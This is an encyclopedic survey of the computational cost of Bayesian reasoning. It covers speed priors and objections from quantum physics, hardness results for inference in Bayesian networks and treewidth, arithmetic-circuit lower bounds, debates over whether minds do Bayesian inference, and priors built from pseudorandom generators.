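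Filan and colleagues describe a polynomial-time predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989 for a narrower class of sources. Each source must run within a polynomial time limit fixed in advance, and for data of length n its program can have a number of bits proportional to log n. There are only polynomially many programs that short, so a computer can consider them all in polynomial time. Allowing much longer programs would include pseudorandom generators with hidden seeds, which no polynomial-time predictor can predict well if one-way functions exist. The predictor has no guarantee for sources that exceed its time limit even slightly, while the guarantee for S_Kt covers sources with any polynomial running time.

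### Christiano's prior over circuits

In *Efficient Induction*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from the *extended Church-Turing thesis*, the claim that a computer can simulate the physical world in polynomial time. He asks what a prior based on this claim would look like.

In his first attempt, a hypothesis is an initial state of N bits together with a logical circuit. At each step, the universe evolves by applying the circuit to the current state, which produces a new state and K bits of observation. If the weight fell exponentially with the size of this description, large universes would have negligible prior probability. One with 10^90 bits of state would start with a probability below 2^-(10^90).

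Christiano therefore describes a universe by two programs, one that prints the initial state and one that prints the circuit. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, the second program can be short, because it only has to place copies of one small circuit at every point. The weight still falls exponentially with the length of the programs, but the penalty for the size of the universe grows only logarithmically. One option he suggests is a penalty of log2 of the number of gates in the circuit. A circuit of 10^90 gates then has a penalty of about 299 bits, and doubling its size adds one bit.

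S_Kt's penalty is also logarithmic, but in total running time, which keeps increasing as the universe ages. A penalty on circuit size applies only once, so each hypothesis keeps a fixed share of the prior. As with M, this puts a fixed limit on the number of wrong guesses if one of the hypotheses is true. But a universe with N bits of state must start repeating within 2^N steps, so no hypothesis of this kind can produce all the digits of pi. Christiano presents the design as a sketch, without proving any theorems or giving a way to compute the prior.

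### The cost of physics

One commenter on Christiano's post called the speed prior "flat-out falsified" by how much computation physics seems to require. Quantum mechanics is the main problem. A *qubit* is a particle or circuit with two basic states that can also be in a combination of both. Describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, and all known general methods for simulating them on an ordinary computer take exponential time.

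For 300 qubits, that means at least 2^300 steps, which a speed prior penalizes by 300 bits. Three hundred informative observations could offset that penalty. For a universe of 10^80 interacting particles, the penalty would be something like 10^80 bits, which is more evidence than any observer can collect. A speed prior would instead favor an imitation that takes less computation. A comment on *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* suggests one in which the machine computes your brain accurately at this moment and approximates everything else.

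The objection relies on the unproved assumption that *BQP* is larger than BPP. BQP is the quantum counterpart of BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most theorists believe the assumption, but proving it would also prove that P and PP are different, which nobody has done.

Schmidhuber accepts the speed prior's consequences as predictions. In the lecture he predicts that large-scale quantum computers that could break codes won't work well. Each additional qubit that works reliably in a hard computation is roughly one bit of evidence against this. A commenter on *a computational complexity argument for many worlds*, a 2024 post by jessicata, cites calculations with 50 interacting qubits that a classical supercomputer could check but not perform, and prototypes with more than 1,000 qubits. Many of those qubits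 go into correcting errors, so this is evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction but not yet a refutation.

Schmidhuber also predicts that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. His third prediction is that a short and fast pseudorandom generator produces apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron. Dai (2002), in *Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications*, cites a paper arguing that such a pattern in quantum randomness would allow faster-than-light communication, which would conflict with relativity as physicists understand it.

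The prediction about randomness depends on the speed prior. There are 2^n programs that copy n random bits. In S_Fast, their combined weight shrinks at least as fast as 2^-n, so a long random history is far less likely than a pseudorandom one. In S_Kt, their combined weight shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, so true randomness remains a serious possibility.

The simplest reply to the objection from physics is to use a quantum computer as the reference machine. Christiano replaces circuits with quantum circuits, a change he considers less arbitrary than it seems. But switching from a classical to a quantum machine can change a speed prior exponentially, whereas switching machines changes M by at most a constant factor. Jessicata objects that a prior shouldn't depend on what physicists have discovered. One can avoid choosing by giving half the weight to each kind of machine, which is at most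 one bit worse than having picked the better one from the start.

Jessicata's own reply is to keep the classical machine and count observers. Suppose that aliens simulate many universes and pick an observer at random from among them. You are then more likely to be in a universe with many observers per step of computation. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. A classical simulation of all the branches takes exponentially long, but it also produces exponentially many observers, so the number per step stays reasonable. It would be tiny only if just one branch contained observers. Jessicata concludes that this favors many worlds, but isn't confident and considers the rule for counting observers the most contentious assumption.

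*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. It gives the step at time t a weight of 1/t². If the universe splits in two at every moment, then after N moments there are 2^N branches, and a classical machine needs about 2^N steps to reach them. That whole stage has a weight of only about 2^-N, so we should hardly expect to find ourselves in it. The post therefore treats our existence as evidence against many worlds, and quantum phenomena as evidence that classical computers can simulate them efficiently. The two posts disagree because they use different rules, neither of which follows from the speed prior itself. The earlier post divides the number of observers by the computation the universe requires, while this one discounts whatever the machine computes late.

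### A cheap world or a limited agent

Someone can believe that the world takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate and still reason only with hypotheses that take little. Weather forecasters know the atmosphere is made of molecules, but they divide it into large cells because no computer could follow every molecule. Such a limit on hypotheses concerns the agent, and it holds however much computation the world requires. The claim that the world itself takes little computation is about physics, and a working quantum computer would be evidence against it.

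Christiano considers the argument for a speed prior that we can't make predictions with inefficient hypotheses, so we might as well discard them. He points out that this would justify a cutoff on running time, not a gradual penalty, and that a cutoff amounts to a maximum size for the universe. He knows of no similar argument for the penalty, and says only that it has worked well so far for screening out physical theories.

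The choice of prior can affect what an agent should do. Hal (2002), in *Re: my current position*, quotes an example from Wei Dai in which cracking an encryption key is worth $4 million to you. You can try to crack it with a quantum computer that costs $2 million or a classical one that costs $3 million. Someone who believes in the speed prior expects the quantum computer to fail and buys the classical one. Someone who believes in M expects both to work and buys the quantum computer because it is cheaper. If the classical computer is certain to work, the quantum computer is the better purchase when its chance of working is above 3/4.

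An agent with limited computing power doesn't have to follow the speed prior here. It can't simulate the quantum computer, so it can't predict the key. But the hypothesis "this machine will print the right key" is easy to state, and the agent can test it by trying the key it prints.

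## Bayesian networks whose posteriors are NP-hard to compute

Solomonoff's prior and the speed priors are hard to compute because they cover so many hypotheses. Designers of diagnosis systems usually start from a much smaller prior, a *Bayesian network*, which describes a fixed list of variables and the direct influences among them. This prior is fast to evaluate and sample, but conditioning it on evidence is NP-hard.

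### A prior made of small tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from u to v, u is a *parent* of v. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a full outcome, in which every variable has a value, is a product of one entry from each table:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

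In *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints*, Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues give an example in which three fair coins are the parents of a fourth variable, v4. The probability that v4 equals 1 is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on whether zero, one, two or three coins show heads. The outcome "heads, tails, heads, and v4 = 1" therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/32. To draw a sample, a program flips the three coins and then draws v4 using the probability for that number of heads. A program can sample from any Bayesian network in the same way, by visiting parents before their children and looking up one row of a probability table for each variable.

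Conditioning on v4 = 1 requires two sums. The outcomes with v4 = 1 have a total probability of 0.306, and those in which the first coin is also heads have a total of 0.129. The posterior probability of heads on the first coin is therefore 0.129 / 0.306, or about 0.42. With 300 unobserved coins, these sums would again have far too many terms to add one by one.

### Cooper's reduction

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. Take this formula with four coins:

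(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x4) and (not x2 or not x3 or not x4)

The network for it has nine variables:

- x1, x2, x3 and x4 are fair coins without parents.
- C1, C2 and C3 stand for the clauses. The parents of each are the three coins in its clause, and its table makes it true exactly when the clause is true.
- A2 is true if C1 and C2 are both true, and A3 is true if A2 and C3 are both true.

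Each clause rules out two of the 16 outcomes, and no outcome violates two clauses, so A3 is true in the other ten and has probability 10/16. For a formula with n variables, each set by a coin, the last variable in the network is true with probability S / 2^n, where S is the number of solutions. This is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a variable in a network has probability zero is therefore NP-hard, even when nothing has been observed, because a program that could do it could solve 3-SAT.

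The chain of "and" variables keeps the network's tables small. A single variable with 1,000 clauses as its parents would need a table with 2^1000 rows. With the chain, a formula with 300 coins and 1,000 clauses becomes a network of 2,299 variables whose tables have 12,296 rows in total, and no variable has more than three parents.

### Posteriors and explanations

Multiplying the probability of the last variable by 2^n gives the number of solutions, so computing exact probabilities is #P-hard. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag credit this result to Dan Roth (1996). They also cite a 2001 proof by Michael Littman, Stephen Majercik and Toniann Pitassi that deciding whether a probability is above a given threshold is PP-complete.

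Finding the most likely full explanation means choosing values for all the unobserved variables at once. Given the evidence that A3 is true, every full explanation contains a solution of the formula, so this task is NP-hard too. However, it doesn't require counting solutions, because the joint probability of an explanation and the evidence is a simple product, and dividing by P(e) doesn't change which explanation is most likely. Deciding whether some full explanation has a joint probability above a given number is therefore in NP.

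A doctor may only want to know which disease a patient has, not every detail of how it developed. Suppose that, given the symptoms, disease A has probability 0.4 and each of three strains of disease B has probability 0.2. A is the most likely full explanation, but B is the most likely disease because its strains have a total probability of 0.6. To compute the probability of a partial explanation, a program has to sum over all the details the explanation leaves open, and there may be exponentially many partial explanations to compare. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) describes finding the most likely partial explanation as NP^PP-hard. NP^PP contains the problems whose yes-answers a program could check in polynomial time with an oracle for PP questions.

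Finding a roughly correct explanation can be just as hard. Kwisthout shows that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the best one's. It is also NP-hard to find one that ranks among the best m, for any fixed m. Even finding an explanation guaranteed to agree with the best one on a single variable is NP-hard.

### Dagum and Luby on approximate posteriors

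When no variables have been observed, a program can estimate the probability that a variable takes a given value by sampling. Ten thousand draws give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Such an estimate can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so this doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem.

Conditioning on evidence makes even rough estimates of probabilities hard to compute. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to approximate a posterior probability to within any constant absolute error below 1/2. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because an algorithm can always answer 1/2.

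To see why, suppose a program has such a guarantee. We give it Cooper's network for a formula with 300 coins, with the evidence that the last variable is true, and ask for the probability that x1 is heads. If the answer is at least 1/2, the true posterior is above zero, so some solution has x1 heads. If the answer is below 1/2, the true posterior is below 1, so some solution has x1 tails. We then add that value of x1 to the evidence, ask about x2, and continue until every coin has a value, which takes 300 questions. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one. If it has none, a quick check shows that the values don't satisfy the formula.

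The proof also works with evidence that always has nonzero probability. One example is the earlier evidence "the formula holds, or y is heads", if y lands heads with probability 2^-600 instead of 1/2. If the formula has no solution, y must be heads, so its posterior probability is 1. If there is at least one solution, the posterior probability that y is heads is at most about 2^-300. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 is enough to distinguish the two cases.

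Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomized algorithm can estimate any posterior to within a fixed percentage in polynomial time if the network has no conditional probabilities close to zero and the number of observed variables is fixed. Their algorithm, a variant of *likelihood weighting*, samples the unobserved variables, keeps the observed ones at their observed values, and weights each run by the probability that the network's conditional probability tables give to those observations.

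If each of k observations always has a probability between l and u, the number of runs needed grows at most in proportion to (u / l)^k. For probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, this factor is 729 with three observations and about 4 × 10^28 with 30. In Cooper's network l is zero, because the last variable is certainly false whenever a clause fails. Adding noise to the observations doesn't help if there are enough of them. Two hundred independent reports that the formula holds, each correct 90% of the time, raise the odds of a solution relative to any single non-solution by a factor of 9^200, or about 10^191, which is far larger than the number of non-solutions, 10^90.

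### Treewidth

Exact inference can be fast when the arrows form a simple pattern, such as a chain. Suppose that a rainy day follows a rainy day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.2, and that day 1 is rainy with probability 0.5. Day 2 is rainy with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and day 3 with probability 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.425. Each day's probability can be computed from the previous day's alone, so reaching day 300 takes about 600 multiplications, even though the days before it have 2^299 possible histories.

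*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from allowing this shortcut. Linking any two parents of the same variable and ignoring the direction of the arrows gives the *moralized graph*. Groups of variables, or *bags*, are then arranged in a tree so that every linked pair shares at least one bag and the bags containing any given variable are connected. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. The network of 300 days has treewidth 1, because each bag needs to hold only two consecutive days. A square grid of 20 by 20 variables has treewidth 20.

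The standard algorithm works from the outer bags inward. In each bag, it sums over the values of the variables that appear in no later bag and passes a table of the results to the next bag. With yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, a table has at most 2^(w+1) entries, so the total work is roughly the number of variables times 2^(w+1). For 1,000 variables, this is about two million steps at treewidth 10 and 2 × 10^18 at treewidth 50. Replacing each sum with a maximum finds the most likely full explanation.

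| Task | Any network | Low treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a full outcome | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Sample the prior | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Compute an exact posterior | #P-hard | Polynomial time |
| Compare a posterior with a threshold | PP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find the likeliest full explanation | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Find the likeliest partial explanation | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard |

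Finding the most probable partial explanation remains hard because a program must finish summing before it maximizes, so it can't always process the variables in the order that keeps the tables small. Cassio de Campos showed in 2011 that the problem is NP-hard even on trees. He also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the answer to within any fixed percentage when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited.

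Engineers often limit the number of parents per variable to keep treewidth down. A variable with 30 parents puts 31 mutually linked variables into the moralized graph, which makes the treewidth at least 30. But Cooper's network shows that a limit of three parents does not guarantee low treewidth.

Rosenkrantz and colleagues found a way to handle variables with many parents. If a variable depends only on how many of its 30 parents are 1, a list of 31 probabilities replaces a table of about a billion rows, and the algorithm can track a count instead of every combination of parent values. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the original graph, without added links between parents, has low treewidth. The restriction on tables is necessary because, with arbitrary tables in a compact format, inference is #P-hard even when the arrows form a tree.

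Finding the best arrangement of bags is also hard. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) mentions an algorithm that takes linear time for each fixed width, but its constants are too large for practical use, so people rely on heuristics. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (Bonnet, 2024) proves that even approximating treewidth to within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard.

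### A lower bound built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Low treewidth is enough for fast exact inference. In 2010 Kwisthout and colleagues set out to show that it is also necessary if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced this hypothesis in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which allows an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps.

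They proved that if ETH is true, no algorithm can decide for every network whether a posterior probability is above zero in time

f(G) × |B|^(o(w / log w))

Here G is the moralized graph, f is any computable function, |B| is the length of the network's description, and w is the treewidth. The little o means the exponent grows more slowly than w / log w. The theorem would rule out an exponent of √w, for example.

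The proof starts from a theorem of Dániel Marx about constraint problems, in which one must assign values to variables and each constraint limits which values two variables can take together. As in Cooper's network, each constraint has a variable that checks it, and "and" variables combine the results. Arranging the "and" variables even in a balanced tree could greatly increase the treewidth, so Kwisthout and colleagues arrange them along the tree of bags. This raises the treewidth by at most three, so a fast algorithm for networks would also give a fast algorithm for constraint problems.

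The theorem applies only to algorithms that must handle every network, and Kwisthout and colleagues leave open whether some networks with high treewidth have other features that make them easy. It also depends on variables with many possible values. If each variable has d values, the standard tables have up to d^(w+1) entries, and the theorem concerns how the exponent of d grows. For yes-or-no variables, the tables have at most 2^(w+1) entries. That number depends only on the graph, so f(G) can absorb it, and the standard algorithm already achieves on these networks the running times that the theorem rules out in general.

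### After the refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which handles formulas with n variables, m clauses and at most k variables per clause, for any fixed k. It decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

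The exponent of 2 grows more slowly than n, so no constant c satisfies ETH. Several simpler proofs followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The savings appear very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is 1.06n for 300 variables, 0.97n for a million and 0.46n for 10^100. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people".

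The 2010 theorem remains valid as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer gives a lower bound. The same is true of Kwisthout's 2015 argument that approximating explanations efficiently requires low treewidth, and of Bonnet's result that computing treewidth exactly takes time exponential in the size of the graph. The lower bounds themselves may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes about everything derived from ETH.

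The NP-, PP- and #P-hardness results still hold, because their reductions do not assume ETH. Dagum and Luby's theorem and Bonnet's theorem on approximating treewidth also hold. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would still imply P = NP, and the new k-SAT algorithm is far from polynomial.

A 2008 result by Venkat Chandrasekaran, Nathan Srebro and Prahladh Harsha, which Kwisthout and Bodlaender list, is further evidence that low treewidth is necessary. It concerns undirected graphical models, which have links instead of arrows, and rules out polynomial-time inference when treewidth is unbounded, assuming that P/poly does not contain NP and that graphs of high treewidth contain large grids. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved a strong form of the assumption about grids. The result should carry over to Bayesian networks, because one can replace each link with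 an observed variable whose parents are the two linked variables. So ETH is no longer needed to show that high treewidth prevents guaranteed polynomial-time inference, though it was needed for the precise exponent.

The k-SAT result appears to imply that the counting algorithm also gives a new method for exact inference in networks of n yes-or-no variables, with a fixed limit on the number of parents and probabilities of at most b binary digits. Each variable has its own b fair coin flips, which form a binary number, and equals 1 if that number is below a threshold taken from its probability table. The network then becomes a formula with (b + 1) × n variables and a fixed maximum clause length. The probability of the evidence is the number of solutions consistent with it, divided by 2^(bn), so two counts give an exact posterior. For fixed b, the running time is 2 to a power that grows more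 slowly than n, whatever the treewidth.

This method doesn't extend to variables with many values. Encoding a variable with d values takes about log2 d bits, and a table relating two such variables can require clauses that include all the bits of both. The clause length then grows with d, but the algorithm needs it to stay fixed. Computational Complexity describes a similar obstacle for the traveling salesman problem, where translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new algorithm to help. So nobody has shown that the exponent in the 2010 theorem can be beaten, or proved from another standard assumption that it can't.

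For binary variables, the open question is whether 2^w is the best possible dependence on treewidth w. The new algorithm improves on 2^n, but w may be much smaller than n, so it doesn't settle this. In *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*, Lampis (2026) derives a lower bound close to 2^w for SAT from a conjecture about k-Sum, the problem of finding k numbers in a list that add up to a target. Since a network can encode a formula at almost the same treewidth, the bound should also apply to exact inference. It doesn't depend on ETH, but the k-Sum conjecture is also about the best possible running time, and the failure of ETH is a reason to be less sure of such conjectures.

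### VP ≠ VNP and compiled networks

Someone who needs many answers from one network can *compile* it into an *arithmetic circuit*, which combines its inputs using only addition and multiplication. In the method Adnan Darwiche published in 2003, the circuit has an input for each table entry and a switch for each value of each variable. Setting a switch to 0 excludes that value. If the switches exclude exactly the values that contradict the evidence, the circuit outputs the probability of the evidence. Compiling may take a long time, but each answer then takes only one pass through the circuit. For a network with n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, about n × 2^w gates are enough.

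The proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026 concern the size of arithmetic circuits. VP is roughly the set of polynomials that polynomial-size circuits can compute. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many such terms, and its standard example is the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The determinant has small circuits even for large tables. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates for the permanent of an n-by-n table, and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". The bounds hold in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.

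Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, because n^c is only exp(c × log n). But they are far below the size of the best known circuits, about 2^n gates. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, Anthropic's bound for a 1,000-by-1,000 table is about 520,000 gates, fewer than the million entries in the table.

These results have a consequence for compiled networks, which the following argument infers from the theorem. Take n workers and n jobs, and give each pair of worker i and job j a coin whose odds of heads are x_ij to 1. Add variables that check, a few coins at a time, whether every worker and every job has exactly one coin showing heads. With two workers, this happens with probability

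(x11 × x22 + x12 × x21) / ((1 + x11)(1 + x12)(1 + x21)(1 + x22))

The numerator is the permanent of the table of odds. A compiled circuit computes a polynomial that is still correct when the weights of heads and tails don't add up to 1. So if the weights are x_ij for heads and 1 for tails, the circuit outputs the permanent of the x_ij. It therefore needs at least as many gates as the smallest circuit for the permanent.

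The network has only about n² coins and a similar number of checking variables. By VP ≠ VNP, no compiler can give all such networks polynomial-size circuits, even with unlimited time. This limit depends on no conjecture, unlike the claim that NP-hard inference takes more than polynomial time.

A stronger limit has been known since 1982 for the circuits that compilers usually produce, which contain no subtraction. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that computing the permanent without subtraction takes at least n × (2^(n−1) − 1) multiplications, which is more than ten million for n = 20 workers. The new theorem shows that allowing subtraction does not reduce this number to a polynomial, although it does for the determinant.

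VP ≠ VNP does not show that inference is hard for ordinary programs. A circuit has to work for all table entries using only arithmetic, whereas a program can read the digits of particular numbers and branch on them. A program looking for one good explanation also doesn't need a polynomial that covers all of them. Eurasia Review makes the same distinction for a program that looks for one affordable tour. The theorem doesn't rule out approximation either. In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries. Their algorithm can therefore estimate the probability in the workers' network to within 1%, even though no compiler can give these networks small exact circuits.

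### Does intractability count against a Bayesian mind?

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and causal reasoning as Bayesian inference. If exact inference is NP-hard, a brain presumably can't perform it on every network it could represent. Defenders of these models usually answer that the brain only approximates the posterior.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximation doesn't solve the problem, because approximating posteriors and explanations is NP-hard too. In their view, a modeler has to say which inputs people can handle and show that inference on those inputs is tractable. Possible restrictions include low treewidth and having few variables to explain.

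Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in 2016 that the brain draws samples and never calculates probabilities. Drawing only a few samples would explain some of the systematic errors people make. Edward Vul and colleagues had argued in 2014 that very few samples can be enough. Suppose one of two options is correct with probability 0.7. Always picking the likelier option gives the right answer 70% of the time, following a single posterior sample 58%, and following the majority of three samples about 61%. If each sample takes time that could be used for the next decision, stopping after one may be the best policy.

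This argument reduces the number of samples but not the time needed to draw each one. In Cooper's network, a single sample from the posterior given that the last variable is true contains a solution of the formula, so drawing even one sample is as hard as solving 3-SAT. Samplers that change one variable at a time avoid computing P(e), but may take exponentially long before their states resemble draws from the posterior.

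*Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 review, looks for the procedure that gives the best results among those available to a brain, taking time and effort into account. The answer doesn't have to be close to the posterior. In one model, people's estimates stay too close to an initial guess because people stop adjusting when further steps are no longer worth the effort. NP-hardness is not an objection to such a model, because the model doesn't require any particular accuracy. Patricia Rich, Mark Blokpoel, Ronald de Haan and van Rooij replied in 2020 that finding a well-adapted set of procedures may itself be intractable for evolution or learning. This is a serious objection to the claim that people use the best possible procedure, but less so if the claim is only that they use a fairly good one.

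The hardness theorems are about the worst case, and nobody thinks people can reliably solve 3-SAT formulas with 300 variables in their heads. The theorems refute the claim that the mind approximates the posterior for every network it can represent, but not a Bayesian model of a particular task whose structure makes inference easy. The critics have the stronger argument about what a general theory has to explain, but defenders can meet their demand for restrictions.

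Kwisthout's 2015 paper gives the kind of result the critics asked for. For a restricted version of the problem, a randomized algorithm can find the most likely explanation with high probability, even at high treewidth, as long as that explanation is probable enough. If the explanation has a posterior probability of 0.6 and samples from the posterior are available, it will make up a majority of 101 samples about 98% of the time. The restrictions are needed because a probable explanation can still be hard to find when the evidence is very improbable. In the example with the biased coin y, one side has a posterior probability of almost exactly 1, but finding which one is NP-hard.

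People who fail to compute the posterior may not be irrational if computing it is NP-hard, because they may have had no feasible way to do better. This assumes that people are irrational only when they could have done better. One can instead treat the posterior as a standard of accuracy that nobody fully meets, in which case the difficulty of computing it is irrelevant.

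## Priors that are easy to sample and hard to update

The hardness theorems for Bayesian networks are worst-case results, so an agent might never encounter the evidence that makes conditioning hard. A pseudorandom generator gives a prior for which conditioning is hard on nearly all the evidence drawn from that prior.

### A coin and a generator

Someone flips a fair coin. On tails, they write down 2n fair random bits. On heads, they draw n fair random bits, called the *seed*, and run a pseudorandom generator G that stretches the seed into 2n bits. An agent knows the code of G and sees the resulting 2n-bit string y, but not the coin or the seed. It has to give the probability that the coin landed heads.

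The string y had probability 2^-2n if the coin landed tails, and at least 2^-n if it landed heads and some seed produces y. The posterior odds of heads are therefore at least 2^n to 1 for every string in the generator's range, and zero for every other string. For example, let n be 2, and suppose the four seeds produce 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. Given 1011, the odds of heads are 1/4 to 1/16, or 4 to 1, so the posterior probability of heads is 4/5. Given 0000, which no seed produces, it is 0.

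With n = 128, the string has 256 bits, and the odds for a string in the range are at least 3.4 × 10^38 to 1. A truly random string falls in the range with probability at most 2^-128, so an agent that computed the exact posterior would guess the coin wrongly less than once in 10^38 attempts.

A polynomial-time agent can do almost nothing with the same string. Let q be the probability of heads that it reports. Its average squared error is

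1/2 × (average of (1 − q)² on generator strings) + 1/2 × (average of q² on random strings)

No efficient test can tell the two kinds of string apart, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, so replacing the generator strings with random ones changes the first average by at most some tiny ε. The total is then the average of ((1 − q)² + q²) / 2, which is never below 1/4. The agent's error is therefore at least 1/4 − ε/2, and always answering 1/2 gets 1/4. If ε is one in a million, the agent guesses the coin correctly at most 50.00005% of the time.

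The agent could try every seed, but at 10^18 seeds per second this would take about 11 trillion years. Rejection sampling is no better, because if one seed produces y, it takes about 2^129 draws on average to see y once.

Prediction fails in the same way. Suppose the agent has read the first 200 bits of a generator string. The exact odds of heads are at least 2^72 to 1, and usually only one seed fits, so the exact posterior predicts the other 56 bits with near certainty. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. So the polynomial-time agent can only guess each of the 56 bits.

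### What the example assumes

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that either exists. The definition also only describes what happens as n grows, so for a particular generator with a 128-bit seed, the evidence is that people have tried to break it and failed. Such generators are in everyday use. The machine learning library Jax, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

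The example fails for every generator only if an attack works against all of them. Aaronson expects that some of the algorithms AI systems find "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", but an efficient attack on one candidate would be little evidence about the security of the others. Leonid Levin also constructed a function that is one-way if any function is.

### Samplable and evaluable distributions

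The distribution of y is samplable, because a program only has to flip coins and run G. It is not evaluable if G is a pseudorandom generator. With n = 128, a string outside the range of G has probability 2^-257, and a string in the range has probability at least 2^-129. A program that estimated the probability of y to within a factor of a billion would therefore show whether y is in the range of G.

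The joint distribution of the coin, the seed and y is easy to evaluate, since a program can run G on the given seed and compare the result with y. But the agent can't see the seed, and summing the probabilities over all possible seeds is hard.

Ben-David, Chor and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity* (1989, final version 1992) that if one-way functions exist, some samplable distribution is not dominated by any evaluable one. This holds even if the evaluable distribution only has to give each string a fraction of the probability that the samplable one gives it, where the fraction can shrink as 1 divided by a polynomial in the string's length.

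The proof is simplest for a one-way function f that is one-to-one and keeps the length of its input. The sampler picks a random n-bit string x and outputs f(x) and a prefix of x of random length. Each possible pair has probability 1 / (n × 2^n). Suppose an evaluable distribution Q gives every such pair at least a fraction 1/n^c of that probability. Call a string z *heavy* for y if Q gives the pair (y, z) probability at least 1 / (n^(c+1) × 2^n). There are 2^n values of y and Q's probabilities add up to 1, so a value of y has at most n^(c+1) heavy strings on average.

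A program can then invert f. Given y = f(x), it starts with the empty string and repeatedly extends the strings it has by a 0 or a 1, keeping only the heavy ones. Every prefix of x is heavy, so the search reaches x, and for most y it visits only polynomially many strings. This contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. An agent restricted to priors it can evaluate must therefore give some outcomes of this simple source far too little probability.

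Ben-David and colleagues also considered distributions for which a program can compute cumulative probabilities, the total probability of all strings up to a given one in alphabetical order. These distributions are always samplable, because a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string at which the total passes that number. Anyone can also work back from the string to random bits that would produce it, so someone who generates hard problems this way has no advantage in solving them. A general sampler may give its user an advantage, as when someone multiplies two random primes and so knows the factors of the product.

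*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) gives a distribution that is easy to sample but whose probabilities are hard to compute, assuming only that #P is hard, with no cryptographic assumption. Each output bit is the "or" of at most three fair coins. For example, take three coins x1, x2 and x3, and add a switch coin z for each pair. For each pair, the sampler prints z and then the "or" of z and the pair's two x coins. Suppose all the second bits are 1, the switches for the pairs (x1, x2) and (x2, x3) are 0, and the switch for (x1, x3) is 1. The x coins must then satisfy "(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3)", which holds in five of their eight outcomes. The switches have the required values with probability 1/8, so the printed string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. With n coins in place of three, computing such probabilities exactly means counting the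 solutions of any formula of this form, which is #P-hard.

Yet an agent can learn this sampler exactly from its outputs. An "or" of three coins is 0 one time in eight, so the frequency of zeros shows how many coins feed each bit. Two such bits are both 0 one time in 64 if they share no coins and one time in 32 if they share one. Kearns and colleagues use such frequencies to reconstruct the whole circuit in polynomial time, except for the names of the coins. The agent can then simulate the source perfectly but can't calculate how probable a given output was.

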